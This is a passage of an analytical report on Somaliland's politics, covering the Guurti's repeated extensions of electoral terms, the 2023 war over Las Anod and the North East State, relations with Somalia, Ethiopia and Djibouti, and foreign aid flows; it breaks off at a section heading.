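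Silanyo had the strongest grounds for refusing a result. He had lost by a tiny margin in a flawed vote, he had once led a rebel army, and his supporters were already in the streets. Chatham House reports that he accepted the defeat only after great debate, evidently for the sake of his country. The wars of the 1990s had ended only six years earlier, and a violent dispute would also have ruined Somaliland's case for recognition.

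Losing candidates could also win later. Silanyo accepted his defeat and became president at the next election. Irro also accepted his defeat in 2017, although his party complained of fraud, and he won the next election. A politician has more to gain from waiting than from fighting if he believes the next election will happen and give him another chance.

The two presidents voted out of office, Rayale and Bihi, lost by 16 and 29 points. Such results are hard to dispute, and a president who tried would have had to rely on soldiers drawn from many clans. No Somaliland president has yet lost a very close election. In 2003 the disputed votes favoured the incumbent.

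### How the Guurti extends terms

Elected officials are supposed to serve five years, but presidential elections have come about every seven years. The lower house elected in 2005 sat until 2021, and Horn Diplomat's *Somaliland House of Elders Extend 2 Years for the House Representatives* (2019) counted six extensions of its term. Local elections took place in 2002, 2012 and 2021. Somaliland Chronicle's *Is Somaliland a Democracy?* (2026) found that the authorities had missed every constitutional election deadline since the party system began.

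The electoral commission usually asks for more time, and the Guurti decides how much to give. The constitution sets no limit. On three occasions the elders granted at least twice what the commission had requested:

| Year | Whose term | Commission's request | Guurti's extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | President and lower house | 12 months | 24 months |
| 2022 | President | 9 months | 24 months |
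| 2026 | Lower house and local councils | 10 months | 27 months |

Some of the delay has a technical cause. The commission scans voters' irises to make a new register for each round of elections, rather than updating a permanent one. This takes months and gives the parties something new to quarrel over. The method is meant to prevent fraud like that of 2008 and 2009, but it is expensive. The elections of 2021 cost $21.8 million, or nearly $20 for each registered voter, compared with an average of $4.50 in sub-Saharan Africa. Somaliland's government paid 70 per cent of the total.

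Members of the Guurti have an interest in delay because their own term ends a year after the lower house's, so whenever they extend that house's term, they extend their own. This helps explain why the Guurti doubles the time requested, which technical problems do not. Walls and Kibble also describe an apparent exchange of favours under Rayale, who extended the Guurti's term in May 2006 and received several extensions from it.

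The Guurti has never been elected. Under the constitution, its members should face some form of election every six years, but parliament has never passed a law setting out how. Some members have sat since 1993, and when others die, their seats pass to sons or nephews. Somaliland Chronicle counts nine extensions of the Guurti's own mandate since 1997.

The 2022 extension involved the most violence. On 11 August, before the Guurti voted, security forces fired on people in Hargeisa protesting the expected delay, killing at least five and injuring more than a hundred. On 1 October, the Guurti met in a closed session and gave Bihi two more years and its own members five (Somaliland Chronicle, *Somaliland Guurti Extends President Bihi's Term by two years*, 2022). Irro called the decision illegal and said his party would stop recognising Bihi as president in November. Irro won the presidency when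 the delayed election was held.

Foreign governments have sometimes objected to election delays. After the Guurti extended the lower house's term to January 2022, a group of Somaliland's partners complained publicly that the decision harmed Somaliland's democratic credentials (UNSOM, *On delays to Somaliland parliamentary and local council elections*). Somaliland held the elections eight months before the extension ran out. The partners' pressure may have helped, since Somaliland's leaders care about such credentials, but the political parties had also been negotiating a date.

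### The elections due in 2026

Parliamentary and local elections were due on 31 May 2026, and Irro had promised to hold them on time, as Dawan Africa's *Somaliland President Reaffirms Commitment to Timely Elections* reported. On 31 January the electoral commission postponed them for ten months, blaming drought, insecurity and disagreements about voter registration. Irro sent the matter to the Guurti in April.

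On 28 April the elders voted for a 27-month election delay, with no votes against. The lower house and the councils will stay in office until 7 October 2028, and the Guurti until 7 October 2029 (Goth 2026). The official reasons included conflict in several regions, drought, and economic trouble caused by instability in the Middle East. These problems are real, but the commission already knew about the drought and the insecurity when it asked for a ten-month delay. Somaliland Current's *Inside Somaliland's 27-Month Election Delay* (2026) quotes anonymous insiders who say the longer delay came out of private political talks. Their account is plausible but unconfirmed.

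Guleid Ahmed Jama, a human rights lawyer, told Horn Diplomat that the elders of the Guurti had a conflict of interest and that Irro should challenge them. Irro was in the United Arab Emirates when they voted. A president cannot veto an extension but can refer it to the Constitutional Court, which no president has done. If he does nothing, it becomes law after 21 days. Irro's record made a challenge awkward, because the Guurti had extended the lower house's term three times while he was that house's speaker, and he had not called those extensions unconstitutional.

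In July 2026 Irro promised to pay for another nationwide voter registration, but the announcement, which allAfrica carried, gave no election date. The same month the Guurti's speaker, Suleiman Mohamoud Adan, resigned at 92. WardheerNews' *Somaliland Guurti Speaker Steps Down After More Than Two Decades* (2026) reports that supporters credited him with defusing political crises and that critics blamed him for the extensions. In 2002 Adan led an association that at first refused to register because it considered the whole electoral process corrupt.

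### Women and the press

Women can vote and stand for office, but very few have won. In 2009 Somaliland had two female councillors, in Berbera and Gabiley, out of more than 300. Thirteen women stood for the lower house in 2021 and none won. The Guurti has always been almost entirely male.

Elections have done less than one might expect to open politics to women, because candidates still depend on clans to deliver votes. A married woman has ties to both her father's clan and her husband's. Those ties had helped women make peace in Sanaag, but they make elders reluctant to back women for parliament, because the elders want a member who will represent their clan alone. Campaigners have sought a quota of reserved seats for years. SORADI's 2011 conference endorsed the idea, but parliament has not put an effective quota into law.

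Somaliland has had a critical press since the 1990s, and its governments have repeatedly arrested journalists. In 2007 a court jailed three journalists from the newspaper *Haatuf*, which had printed allegations of corruption against Rayale and his wife. They were released after an international campaign. Walls and Kibble trace such arrests to habits formed under Siad Barre, whose regime Rayale and many of his officials had served. But restrictions continued after Rayale left office. In their statement about the delayed elections, foreign partners complained of seemingly arbitrary detentions, and in April 2026 guards kept independent journalists out of the parliamentary compound while the Guurti voted.

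### Clan mediation and the voters' choice

In *Fragility within Stability*, Richards (2020) argues that clan institutions have helped Somaliland's political system survive its crises. Elders belong partly to the government and partly to society, so people have someone to turn to when the president, parliament and courts are deadlocked. Elders can also bend rules that would otherwise lead to a confrontation. Richards accepts that politics has compromised the Guurti, which now mediates disputes within a government it belongs to, but judges that its stabilising influence still outweighs the problems.

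There is good evidence that mediation has made elections safer. It prevented a fight in 2001 and rescued the presidential election after the shootings of 2009. Yet religious leaders, researchers, foreign diplomats and other go-betweens did much of this work outside the Guurti. In 2015 the vice-president, a Gadabursi, proposed talks after the Guurti's own decision had caused a dispute, according to the International Crisis Group. The evidence therefore supports mediation more strongly than it supports the Guurti's present powers.

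The opposing view is that constant bargaining leaves voters with little to decide. Phillips and Elder's account of the small elite's hold on the economy fits this view. The parties offer similar policies, and clan leaders bargain over candidates before anyone votes. SORADI adds that each missed deadline has led the parties to negotiate a new agreement among themselves instead of following the constitution. Once politicians expect such a deal, the legal election date does little to constrain them.

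The results do not support the strongest version of this view, that elders can simply decide elections. If they could, the 2003 vote would not have been decided by 80 ballots. Rayale could not have won it without many Isaaq votes, and he took 38 per cent in Hargeisa region. Voters have also removed two presidents and twice given the opposition a majority in the lower house. They have a real choice between leaders, but much less choice between policies and no say over when elections are held.

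Mediation does not require that last restriction. Elders could still settle disputes if each extension were limited to the time the electoral commission requested. But members of parliament would have to support such a limit, and they have gained from the extensions too.

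## Where Somaliland's authority stopped: the eastern regions and the war over Las Anod

Somaliland's government has never controlled all the land it claims. In the south-east and north-east, where most people are Dhulbahante or Warsangeli, it had little presence for most of the time after 1991. It held Las Anod, the capital of Sool region, from 2007 until protests forced its troops out around New Year 2023. It then fought a war over the town and lost. A regional government that belongs to Somalia now runs the town.

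### Two claims to the same land

Somaliland's eastern border is the line that Britain and Italy agreed on in 1894, but neighbouring Puntland does not accept it. Clan delegates founded Puntland at Garowe in 1998 as a self-governing part of a future federal Somalia. It was meant for the Harti clans, and its founders divided the main offices among them: the presidency went to the Majerteen, the largest clan, the vice-presidency to the Dhulbahante, and the speakership of parliament to the Warsangeli. Puntland's charter claimed Sool, eastern Sanaag and the Buhoodle district, which are all on Somaliland's side of the 1894 line.

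Hoehne's *Between Somaliland and Puntland* (2015) describes Somaliland's claim as territorial and Puntland's as genealogical. Somaliland's law grants citizenship to anyone whose paternal ancestors lived in the protectorate before 26 June 1960. Puntland claims the areas where the Harti, who include the Dhulbahante, live. A Dhulbahante man from Las Anod therefore counts as both a Somalilander and a Puntlander, whatever his own wishes.

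Hoehne, an anthropologist, began travelling through the area in 2002, when neither Somaliland nor Puntland had much control over it. Drivers going east from Burao swapped their Somaliland number plates for Somali ones. Police in Las Anod made him buy a Puntland visa, and police in Garowe, Puntland's capital, then told him to buy another because they did not accept visas from Las Anod.

He estimated that by the 2000s about 30 per cent of Somaliland's territory and 20 per cent of its population were still not integrated into the new state, though he warned that all such figures were rough. The population figure is close to the Darod clans' 19 per cent in the British figures of 1961. It doesn't measure opinion, since some Dhulbahante and Warsangeli worked with Hargeisa.

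### Why many in the east rejected independence

Some Dhulbahante and Warsangeli later said that they had no real choice at Burao in 1991. Hoehne also cites the political scientist Daniel Compagnon, who thought that these clans had their own reasons to leave Somalia. Militias of the Hawiye, a southern clan family, were killing Darod people in Mogadishu, and a separate north offered safety. But people who wanted to escape Mogadishu in 1991 had not necessarily agreed to leave Somalia for good.

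The Dhulbahante also remembered the past differently. Somaliland's national memorials commemorate Barre's war on the Isaaq, in which most Dhulbahante sided with the government. Many Dhulbahante prefer to recall the Dervishes, a religious army that fought the British from 1899 to 1920 and that later Somali nationalists treated as heroes. This attachment may be fairly new. The Dervish wars devastated the Dhulbahante, and two scholars who had worked in the protectorate in the 1950s told Hoehne that they did not remember the clan making so much of the Dervishes.

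The Dhulbahante were still willing to bargain in 1993. While the national conference met at Borama, they held a separate conference at Boocame, in Sool. Opponents of Somaliland, many of them living abroad, wanted the clan to boycott Borama, but the elders sent about fifty delegates. The Boocame meeting also set up a council of 33 men to run Sool.

President Egal had little money to spend in the east and knew he could not easily win it over, so he paid important elders for their loyalty. Garaad Abdiqani, the senior Dhulbahante leader who had opened peace talks with the Isaaq in 1990, was moderately favourable to Somaliland at first. Then the Hargeisa conference of 1996–97 rejected his list of delegates from Sool. Hoehne suggests that Egal may have wanted to bring in other branches of the clan. Meanwhile, opponents of independence held a second conference at Boocame, which prepared the way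 for the Dhulbahante to join Puntland.

### The capture of Las Anod and the first revolts

Egal and Puntland's first president, Abdullahi Yusuf, seem to have informally agreed to leave the disputed land alone. The agreement broke down in late 2002, when Somaliland was preparing for its first elections and tried to extend its control to Las Anod. Puntland sent troops. The two armies, both including local recruits, fought on and off for years, and Somaliland took the town in October 2007.

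By then many people in the borderlands thought that neither government served them. In 2009 Dhulbahante opponents of Somaliland formed an administration called SSC, after Sool, Sanaag and Cayn, their name for the Buhoodle area. Hiraal Institute's *The Las Anod Conflict* (2023) describes how the administration fell apart after battles in 2010 and 2011. One faction signed a ceasefire with Somaliland, others moved to Puntland, and the rest refused to join either side.

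A new administration, Khatumo State, followed in January 2012, but the Dhulbahante sub-clans were divided over it. That June, after talks in Dubai, a former SSC faction handed its forces and weapons to Somaliland. Another agreement in 2017 seemed to settle the region's place in Somaliland.

Puntland's rule also met resistance, even from people who shared Harti descent. From 2006 its forces fought Warsangeli militias in the Golis Mountains.

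### Killings and grievances in Las Anod

Under President Silanyo, the government and aid agencies repaired Las Anod's hospital, its university and several roads. Emigrants paid for much more, including the water supply and new hotels. But gunmen were killing prominent people in the town. *Conflict in Las Anod and Crisis in Somaliland*, written by a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies during the first weeks of the 2023 war, cites accounts of more than 100 assassinations from 2009 onwards.

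Many Dhulbahante believed that Somaliland's authorities had ordered the killings or allowed them. They pointed out that the town was full of soldiers and police, who had made no meaningful arrests. Many of the victims, however, came from a sub-clan that largely supported Somaliland, and nobody has established who was responsible. The failure to solve the murders still did great damage. In the 1990s a clan's own elders had answered for crimes on its land, but in Las Anod the government had taken over that responsibility and was not fulfilling it.

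Residents also complained of an "economic embargo". Officials often advised aid workers to sleep in Aynabo, a nearby Isaaq town, and to visit Las Anod only by day. DIIS considers the complaint about aid workers partly unfair, because the UN and aid agencies had strict security rules of their own. Of 97 scholarships for Somaliland students at Ethiopian universities in 2022, one went to a student from Sool.

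In October 2022, shortly before the crisis, Somaliland apparently revoked the qaad import licence of a local businessman known as Jabutawi. It reportedly gave the sole licence for Kenyan qaad to a company owned by members of President Bihi's sub-clan. Hundreds of families in Las Anod depended on Jabutawi's businesses for work.

The Warsangeli had a different grievance. The beel system had reserved seats for them, but after the 2021 election they had no member in the lower house.

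### The war of 2023

On 26 December 2022 gunmen killed Abdifatah Abdullahi Abdi, a popular young opposition politician, as he left a mosque in Las Anod. Crowds protested against the Somaliland officials and forces in the town, and the forces opened fire, reportedly killing as many as twenty people. On 3 January Somaliland's forces killed one of Jabutawi's bodyguards, and men loyal to him took up arms. The forces then left the town. DIIS says at one point that they withdrew to calm the situation and at another that Jabutawi's men pushed them out.

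Dhulbahante elders met in Las Anod from 28 January. A committee of 33, together with 13 traditional elders, declared that the region rejected Somaliland and would form a federal state within Somalia, called SSC-Khatumo. According to DIIS, Somaliland's forces disrupted the announcement by shelling the town. Heavy fighting began on 6 February, and Amnesty International reports in *Somaliland* (2023) that each side blamed the other for starting the fighting.

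Amnesty concluded that Somaliland's forces had shelled the town indiscriminately. Witnesses said most of the fire came from the east, where the army had bases, and satellite images showed much of the damage on that side. Amnesty identified remains of 107 mm rockets, which are too inaccurate for use in a populated area. Shells or rockets hit the general hospital at least four times. The Dhulbahante fighters were mostly inside the town. Amnesty called on all parties to end indiscriminate attacks.

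Several organisations tried to count the victims during the first months. The EastAfrican's *UN says Somaliland clashes have displaced over 185,000 people* (2023) gives the UN humanitarian office's estimate of how many people had fled. Hiiraan Online's *UN expert expresses alarm at high number of civilian casualties in Somalia* (2023) gives figures from Isha Dyfan, the UN's independent expert on human rights in Somalia. Amnesty used records from five hospitals, 37 interviews, and reports from the media, aid groups and Somaliland's government, and took its displacement figures from humanitarian groups.

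| Source of the figures | Published | Killed | Injured | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN humanitarian office | February 2023 | – | – | Over 185,000 |
| Isha Dyfan | February 2023 | At least 63 | Over 363 | – |
| DIIS | Early 2023 | At least 150 | About 600 | 185,000 |
| Amnesty | April 2023 | Over 100 | Over 600 | 154,000–203,000 |

These figures cover only the first part of the war. DIIS's count leaves out Somaliland's losses, and Amnesty's includes fighters as well as civilians. The shelling and siege lasted about six months, so the final toll must be higher, but nobody has established it.

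The UN Security Council, Britain and 14 other governments called on Somaliland to withdraw its forces at once. Inside Somaliland, the Garhajis publicly condemned the violence. Warsangeli fighters joined the Dhulbahante, and later in 2023 the eastern militias defeated Somaliland's army. Hoehne (2026) writes in *Why the US should not recognize Somaliland* that the president's legitimacy now extends no farther east than Oog, about 85 kilometres west of Las Anod.

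### Hargeisa's account and its opponents'

On 30 January 2023, a week before the main fighting began, Bihi blamed the unrest on "terrorists". His government strongly implied that al-Shabaab was behind it, and later said that forces from Puntland and Somalia were involved. The government presented the war as a defence of Somaliland's territory against people trying to detach part of it.

The government also ordered journalists not to publish anything that might make the situation worse, and a court later sentenced one journalist, Bushaaro Ali Mohamed, to a year in prison. In an analysis on allAfrica (2026), Abdurahman Nur argues that Hargeisa needed to present the conflict as terrorism because terrorism is a security problem, whereas a whole population rejecting its rule would damage its case for recognition.

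There is little evidence that terrorists caused the war. DIIS thought that al-Shabaab might exploit the conflict and that some Dhulbahante figures were inciting violence, but it found real grievances behind the revolt. Bihi had also called protesters in Hargeisa in August 2022 terrorists. Hoehne traces opposition in the east to before al-Shabaab existed. He admits that he came to identify with the Dhulbahante during his fieldwork, but Hiraal's account of the SSC and Khatumo also shows organised resistance long before 2022.

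Hargeisa has a better argument about the border. Somaliland's case for statehood rests on the borders of 1960, and it would have no fixed territory if any clan could leave when it disliked the government. Dhulbahante and Warsangeli delegates also took part in the conferences at Burao and Borama, and many younger Isaaq nationalists regard the two clans' later opposition as treason.

The Dhulbahante declaration, however, appealed to self-determination, which Somalilanders also invoke against Mogadishu. Somaliland can reply that its right to independence comes from a colonial border rather than the wishes of a particular group. That argument is consistent, but it makes the consent of people in the east irrelevant, even though Somaliland describes itself as a state built on agreement. Even a valid claim to Las Anod would not justify firing rockets into it.

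### The North East State

SSC-Khatumo became the North East State, with Las Anod as its capital, and Mogadishu recognises it as a federal member state of Somalia. Somalia's president attended the inauguration of its leader, Abdikadir Ahmed Aw-Ali "Firdhiye", in January 2026. In August the prime minister, Hamza Abdi Barre, visited to celebrate the state's first anniversary (allAfrica's *Somalia PM Celebrates First Anniversary of North East State Administration* (2026)). Hoehne reports that the visit included talks about a base for Somalia's army. The new state is also a setback for Puntland, whose charter claims much of the same land.

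Hargeisa still claims to govern Las Anod. When a senior UN delegation visited the town that August, Somaliland's foreign ministry complained that the UN should have notified and consulted it first, allAfrica reported.

In September 2026 President Irro said he had set up a peace committee and hoped it could meet Firdhiye's. According to WardheerNews' *Irro-Firdhiye Peace Overture Opens Door to Reconciliation* (2026), Irro appears to hope that Las Anod will rejoin Somaliland, while Firdhiye wants peaceful relations between neighbours. Two days later, the North East State said it had detained nearly ten people linked to Somaliland's forces and seized three vehicles, according to WardheerNews' *Northeastern State Says It Detained Somaliland-Linked Forces Near Las Anod* (2026).

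Each side has also tried to show that the other's soldiers are deserting. A Somaliland officer publicly defected to the North East State in August (WardheerNews' *Somaliland Officer Defects to North Eastern State with Soldiers and Military Vehicle* (2026)). In November, Kaab TV's *Troops and Military Vehicles Reportedly Defect to Somaliland* (2026) described North East State units leaving their positions in Sanaag. Later that month, the North East State accused Somaliland of backing clan militias there, a charge that The Rio Times' *Somali State Says Somaliland Backs Militias* (2026) describes as unverified.

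Territory was divided roughly as follows in late 2026. The division is least certain in Sanaag, where clans fought near Erigavo in July (WardheerNews' *Renewed Clan Fighting Erupts in Sanaag as Peace Efforts Continue to Falter* (2026)).

| Area | Main groups | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hargeisa, Berbera and Burao | Isaaq | Somaliland |
| Awdal and Salal, in the west | Gadabursi and Issa | Somaliland, with fighting between clan militias |
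| Western Sool, as far as Oog | Isaaq | Somaliland |
| Las Anod and the land around it | Dhulbahante | North East State |
| Buhoodle district | Dhulbahante | Outside Somaliland's control; part of the area the North East State claims |
| Around Erigavo, in Sanaag | Isaaq and Harti clans | Disputed |
| Eastern Sanaag | Warsangeli | Outside Somaliland's control; the North East State and Puntland have rival claims |

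### Why the settlement did not reach the east

At Borama, the eastern clans' share of the votes was slightly larger than their estimated share of the population, so they were not simply shut out of Somaliland's political settlement. But they had options outside Somaliland. From 1998 the Dhulbahante could get a vice-presidency in Puntland, and they now have a state of their own within Somalia. When the Garhajis fell out with Egal in the 1990s, they had no other government to join, and they came back for a larger share of Egal's.

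The government in Hargeisa also bargained differently in the east. At Borama, clans negotiated collectively and chose their own delegates, so their members had reason to accept the result even if they disliked it. In Sool, Egal paid individual elders, and his conference turned away the delegates the senior elder had chosen. Later governments made deals with factions. Such deals could end a round of fighting but did not bind the rest of the clan. Hoehne found that many Dhulbahante and Warsangeli saw their representatives in Hargeisa as the government's pawns.

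Somaliland took Las Anod by force and controlled it for about fifteen years. Some residents benefited, but the government did not gain enough trust to keep control after the unsolved murders. The shelling then united the Dhulbahante, who had been divided over Khatumo in 2012. Every Dhulbahante who spoke to DIIS's researcher in early 2023, including several who had not supported Khatumo before, said that support for SSC-Khatumo was now uniform. These conversations were not a survey, and people may hesitate to disagree in wartime.

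DIIS puts much of the blame on foreign investment and diplomatic attention, which grew after 2018. They gave politicians in the centre more to compete for and made recognition seem possible. That prospect alarmed people who had accepted Somaliland as a way of keeping the peace but never expected it to become independent. This may help explain why the Dhulbahante united when they did, but it cannot explain the opposition itself, because the SSC was fighting Somaliland's army years before most of that money arrived.

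### Fighting in Awdal

The Gadabursi and Issa in the west have a much larger stake in Somaliland, and former president Rayale was a Gadabursi. Yet militias from the two clans fought each other in Awdal and neighbouring Salal for most of 2026. In August the government seized weapons and military vehicles from armed groups (WardheerNews' *Somaliland Moves to Disarm Tribal Militias as Tensions Persist in the West* (2026)), but the violence continued. In November an attack in the port of Zeila killed three people, two of them brothers, according to preliminary reports.

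This is a war between clans and has not so far become a revolt against Somaliland. But people in the west also complain that the state is becoming more Isaaq-dominated. DIIS found almost no infrastructure along the coast towards Zeila, where vehicles often drive on dry riverbeds. It also notes that Awdal has only 13 members in the lower house. That is 16 per cent of the seats, close to the Dir clans' share of the population in 1961, which was 15 per cent. The shortage of roads is therefore probably the stronger complaint.

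The interior minister responded to the latest violence by announcing that more troops would go to the area. WardheerNews' sharply critical *Somaliland’s Military Response Risks Prolonging the Clan Conflict in Awdal and Salal* (2026) argues that the government should have sent elders from neutral clans long ago. Gadabursi elders played that role for the Isaaq in 1992. Soldiers can keep the militias apart for a time, but if either clan decides that the soldiers favour the other, the government will become a party to the conflict.

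## Why no outside power ended Somaliland's self-rule, and what help it received

Somaliland lost Las Anod mainly to militias from the eastern clans. It has never had to defend Hargeisa or Berbera against a foreign army, although its forces are small and no ally had promised to help them. Somalia was too weak to take the territory back. Ethiopia was strong enough to end Somaliland's self-rule but had good reasons to leave it alone.

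### Somalia's long weakness

Somalia had no central government from 1991 to 2000. A peace conference in Djibouti then produced a transitional government, and a conference in Kenya produced another in 2004, but neither controlled much of the country. Phillips counts at least 17 sets of internationally sponsored peace talks for Somalia after June 1991. One of them, in Nairobi, lasted more than two years and ended only after the Kenyan authorities hinted that the delegates should go home.

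Somalia's governments also faced a more dangerous enemy than Somaliland itself. Islamist courts took control of Mogadishu in 2006, and Ethiopia invaded that December to drive them out. Al-Shabaab, which grew out of the courts' militias, then fought the Ethiopians, the government and the African Union troops who came to protect it. The government needed foreign soldiers to hold Mogadishu, so it could not send an army to Hargeisa. It was also short of money. A former Somali finance official reported in 2012 that donors paid for about 70 per cent of its budget.

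The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on all of Somalia in January 1992. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade, the Council began allowing some supplies to government forces in February 2007 but kept conditions on them until December 2023. The embargo made it harder for Mogadishu to build a modern army, but the war with al-Shabaab probably protected Somaliland more. That war left the government no troops to spare for the north, even after 2007, when it could legally obtain weapons.

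The UN came closest to challenging Somaliland's self-rule. *Somaliland’s increasing reliance on Western donors*, a set of doctoral research notes, describes how the UN mission of the early 1990s rejected the secession, tried to set up its own local councils in Somaliland, and even suggested it might send troops to do so. The mission treated Tuur as the SNM's representative after he had lost the presidency, and it dealt with opponents of independence in Sool and Sanaag who had no obvious following. Phillips seems right that no outside power tried to end or prolong the fighting in Somaliland's civil wars, but the UN mission did try to undo the political outcome. It never sent the troops, and it left Somalia in 1995.

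### Ethiopia and Djibouti

Ethiopia had sheltered the SNM during the 1980s, until it made peace with Siad Barre in 1988. Somalia had invaded Ethiopia in 1977, so Ethiopia had little interest in helping to rebuild a strong, united Somalia that might claim the Ogaden again. A friendly government in Hargeisa also gave Ethiopia a quiet border and a possible route to the sea.

Ethiopia opened a liaison office in Hargeisa, accepted Somaliland passports and cooperated with Somaliland's security services against Ogaden rebels and Islamist groups. This cooperation led to attacks on both. The Ogaden rebels attacked Isaaq livestock trucks in response in 2002, and in October 2008 suicide bombers struck the Ethiopian office in Hargeisa, the presidential palace and a UN compound.

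Ethiopia still did not recognise Somaliland. It hosts the African Union, which defends inherited borders, and it has separatist movements of its own. Recognition would also have antagonised any government in Mogadishu, and Ethiopia could get security cooperation and trade without recognising Somaliland. *Off-road policing* (Hills, 2016) calls the relationship between Ethiopia and Somaliland "often uncomfortable". Hills's interviews at Somaliland's interior ministry in 2015 suggested that officials paid more attention to the Ethiopian border than to the north-eastern coast or the disputed east.

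Djibouti had more mixed interests. Its merchants had financed Egal's government, and a war in Somaliland could have spread to the Issa, who live on both sides of the border. But Berbera competes with Djibouti's port for Ethiopian cargo and with Djibouti's quarantine station for livestock. Djibouti also hosted the 2000 conference that created a Somali government claiming Somaliland. A stable but unrecognised neighbour probably suited Djibouti best, since recognition would have made Berbera more attractive to investors and shipping companies.

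### Talks with Mogadishu

For two decades Somaliland's law barred its government from negotiating with Somalia. In February 2012 an international conference in London called for talks to clarify the two sides' "future relations", and Somaliland passed a resolution allowing them. Muhumed, in *The Somaliland-Somalia Talks in 2012-2015* (2022), lists six rounds between June 2012 and December 2014, in Britain, Dubai, Ankara, Istanbul (twice) and Djibouti. A seventh round failed in Istanbul in January 2015, and the process collapsed.

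The early rounds of talks between Somaliland and Somalia's federal government produced agreements. Arab Center Washington DC's *Negotiations between Somaliland and the Federal Government* describes a thirteen-point document from Ankara in April 2013, which covered intelligence-sharing, terrorism, piracy and the dumping of toxic waste at sea. In Istanbul that July, the two sides set aside the question of sovereignty and agreed that Somaliland could receive international aid directly.

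Somaliland and Somalia could not agree on what they were negotiating about. Somaliland wanted to discuss relations between two states, while Somalia regarded the dispute as a domestic matter. Somalia therefore chose its interior minister to lead its technical team, and Somaliland chose its foreign minister, as the Somali research institute ISIR (2020) points out.

In 2019, International Crisis Group found other obstacles to talks between Somaliland and Somalia. Politicians on both sides opposed them, and Somalia's president faced an election in which concessions could hurt him. Several foreign governments were also competing for influence in the region, so each might see another's mediation as a threat. The organisation recommended that the African Union convene talks on security and trade and leave Somaliland's status for later.

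Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, brought the presidents of Somalia and Somaliland together informally in February 2020. They met again on 14 June in Djibouti, with its president as chair, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU should support Somalia–Somaliland talks*. A new joint committee of 14 ministers then met for three days. International Crisis Group's *Somalia-Somaliland* (2020) reported that the talks had stalled again by August as both sides prepared for elections. Djibouti arranged further high-level meetings up to 2023, but these did not settle Somaliland's status either.

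This failure did little harm to either government at first, because Somaliland already governed itself and Somalia already had international recognition. A compromise would have required one of them to give up something it held, and that government's opponents at home would have called the concession treason.

### The Somaliland Development Fund

Aid to Somaliland grew after 2007, when the war in the south and piracy off the Somali coast drew more foreign attention to the region. Most of it still bypassed the government. In 2012 Britain, Denmark and Norway set up the Somaliland Development Fund to pay for projects that Somaliland's ministries had chosen. Donors expected better public services to strengthen the "social contract" between the authorities and the people (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Netherlands, *Somaliland Development Fund Phase II*, 2025).

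The *Project Completion Review* (2018) by DFID, Britain's aid department at the time, puts spending in the Fund's first phase at £52.3 million, or about £9 million a year. Britain gave £25.3 million of the total. A committee of Somaliland ministers and donors selected the projects, and a private company, BMB Mott MacDonald, managed the money. The Fund repaired 156 kilometres of road, against a target of 119, and built 141 of a planned 165 rural water points. Conflict stopped work at two sites in the east.

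The donors had planned to hand control of the Fund to the government in stages if it met targets for revenue and financial management, but progress was too slow and they never did. The government could propose a road but could not move the money to its army or its supporters. Denmark suspended its contribution in early 2017, after a second delay to the presidential election. The suspension halted work on a jetty at Maydh but did not threaten the government's ability to pay its staff.

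The second phase of the Somaliland Development Fund began in 2018. The Somaliland Ministry of Planning and National Development's *Somaliland Development Fund (Phase 2)* lists 13 projects worth $38 million, including the Maydh jetty and running costs for schools and hospitals in Erigavo and Las Anod.

### The special arrangement of 2013

In 2013 donors were reorganising their aid to Somalia under the "New Deal", an international agreement that fragile states should set their own priorities and donors should follow them. This raised the question of which government should set Somaliland's priorities. According to DIIS, Somaliland's officials first heard about the process in early May, only four months before a conference in Brussels was due to approve the plan for Somalia.

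The solution was wording that let each side describe the arrangement in its own way. The Federal Government of Somalia's *The Somali Compact* (2013) "incorporates a Special Arrangement for Somaliland", while the Somaliland Ministry of Planning and National Development's *Somaliland Special Arrangement* (2013) calls it "a separate and distinct part" of the Compact, which Somaliland would carry out through its own government systems. Somaliland still boycotted the Brussels conference because, according to a 2013 article titled *Somaliland*, the organisers did not treat it as an equal partner.

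The Compact covered the years up to 2016, and a "New Partnership for Somalia" replaced it in 2017. Somaliland's position then became less clear. As planning minister, Diriye (2024) wrote a letter to donors, *Special Arrangement for Somaliland Development and Humanitarian Aid*, in which he asked them to deal directly with Hargeisa and proposed a new special arrangement. He also asked them to revive a forum where ministers and donors had coordinated aid. His requests suggest that much of the 2013 system had stopped working.

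### Police and coastguard training

The 2013 arrangement left out security because, according to its text, foreign partners were already supporting that sector "robustly". Britain had helped the coastguard and a special police protection unit, according to a leaked diplomatic cable that Hills cites. The UN trained police, and an EU mission trained the coastguard in navigation, first aid and maritime law.

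Hills found that this had produced very little capacity by 2015. The coastguard had 600 officers but lacked seagoing boats, vehicles and fuel, so it could not patrol. Its salary budget was $56,000 a month, or about $93 per officer, and many earned nearly as much again guarding hotels and oil installations. At a UN-supported police station in Hargeisa, the EU mission set up a system for residents to report crimes by text message, but nobody used it in the months that followed. Hills suggests that Somaliland's governments tolerated police projects like this because they brought vehicles and buildings while changing little else.

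### Aid beside the state budget

Since the early 2010s, the government has tried to count the aid it receives, but its figures have gaps. Ibrahim (2015), in *Aid Envelope Report*, recorded donor commitments for 2014 of about $90 million for development and $56 million for humanitarian relief, but the United States, Turkey, the Netherlands and several other donors had not replied to his office.

The latest figures are for 2024 and come from the Somaliland Ministry of Planning and National Development's *Leading Macro-Economics Indicators* (2026). The last row below gives the 2024 budget of 2.32 trillion shillings, converted at the January 2025 exchange rate.

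| Money in 2024 | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Aid through international non-governmental organisations | 119.5 million |
| Aid through UN agencies | 79.3 million |
| Somaliland Development Fund | 10.5 million |
| World Bank | 9.2 million |
| GIZ, the German aid agency | 3.3 million |
| **Total aid** | **221.8 million** |
| **Central government budget** | **About 230 million** |

Aid was almost as large as the central government's budget. But 90 per cent of it went through UN agencies and international non-governmental organisations, and less than 5 per cent went through the Development Fund, the channel the government had the most influence over. Remittances from emigrants brought in much more foreign currency. The central bank recorded $1.12 billion of them in 2024, about five times the aid. This figure is far more reliable than the old estimates, although it may include some traders' capital.

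For 2026 the finance minister presented a wider "national budget" that includes some of the aid. It totals about $424.5 million, according to Duale's *Somaliland Cabinet Endorses Record $424 Million Budget for 2026*. World Bank and African Development Bank projects make up 17 per cent and other donor agencies 8 per cent, according to Somaliland Current's *Somaliland Council of Ministers Approves the 2026 Fiscal Year Budget*. Outsiders therefore provide about a quarter, or $106 million. The central government's own share is about $265 million.

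### Did Somaliland have a patron?

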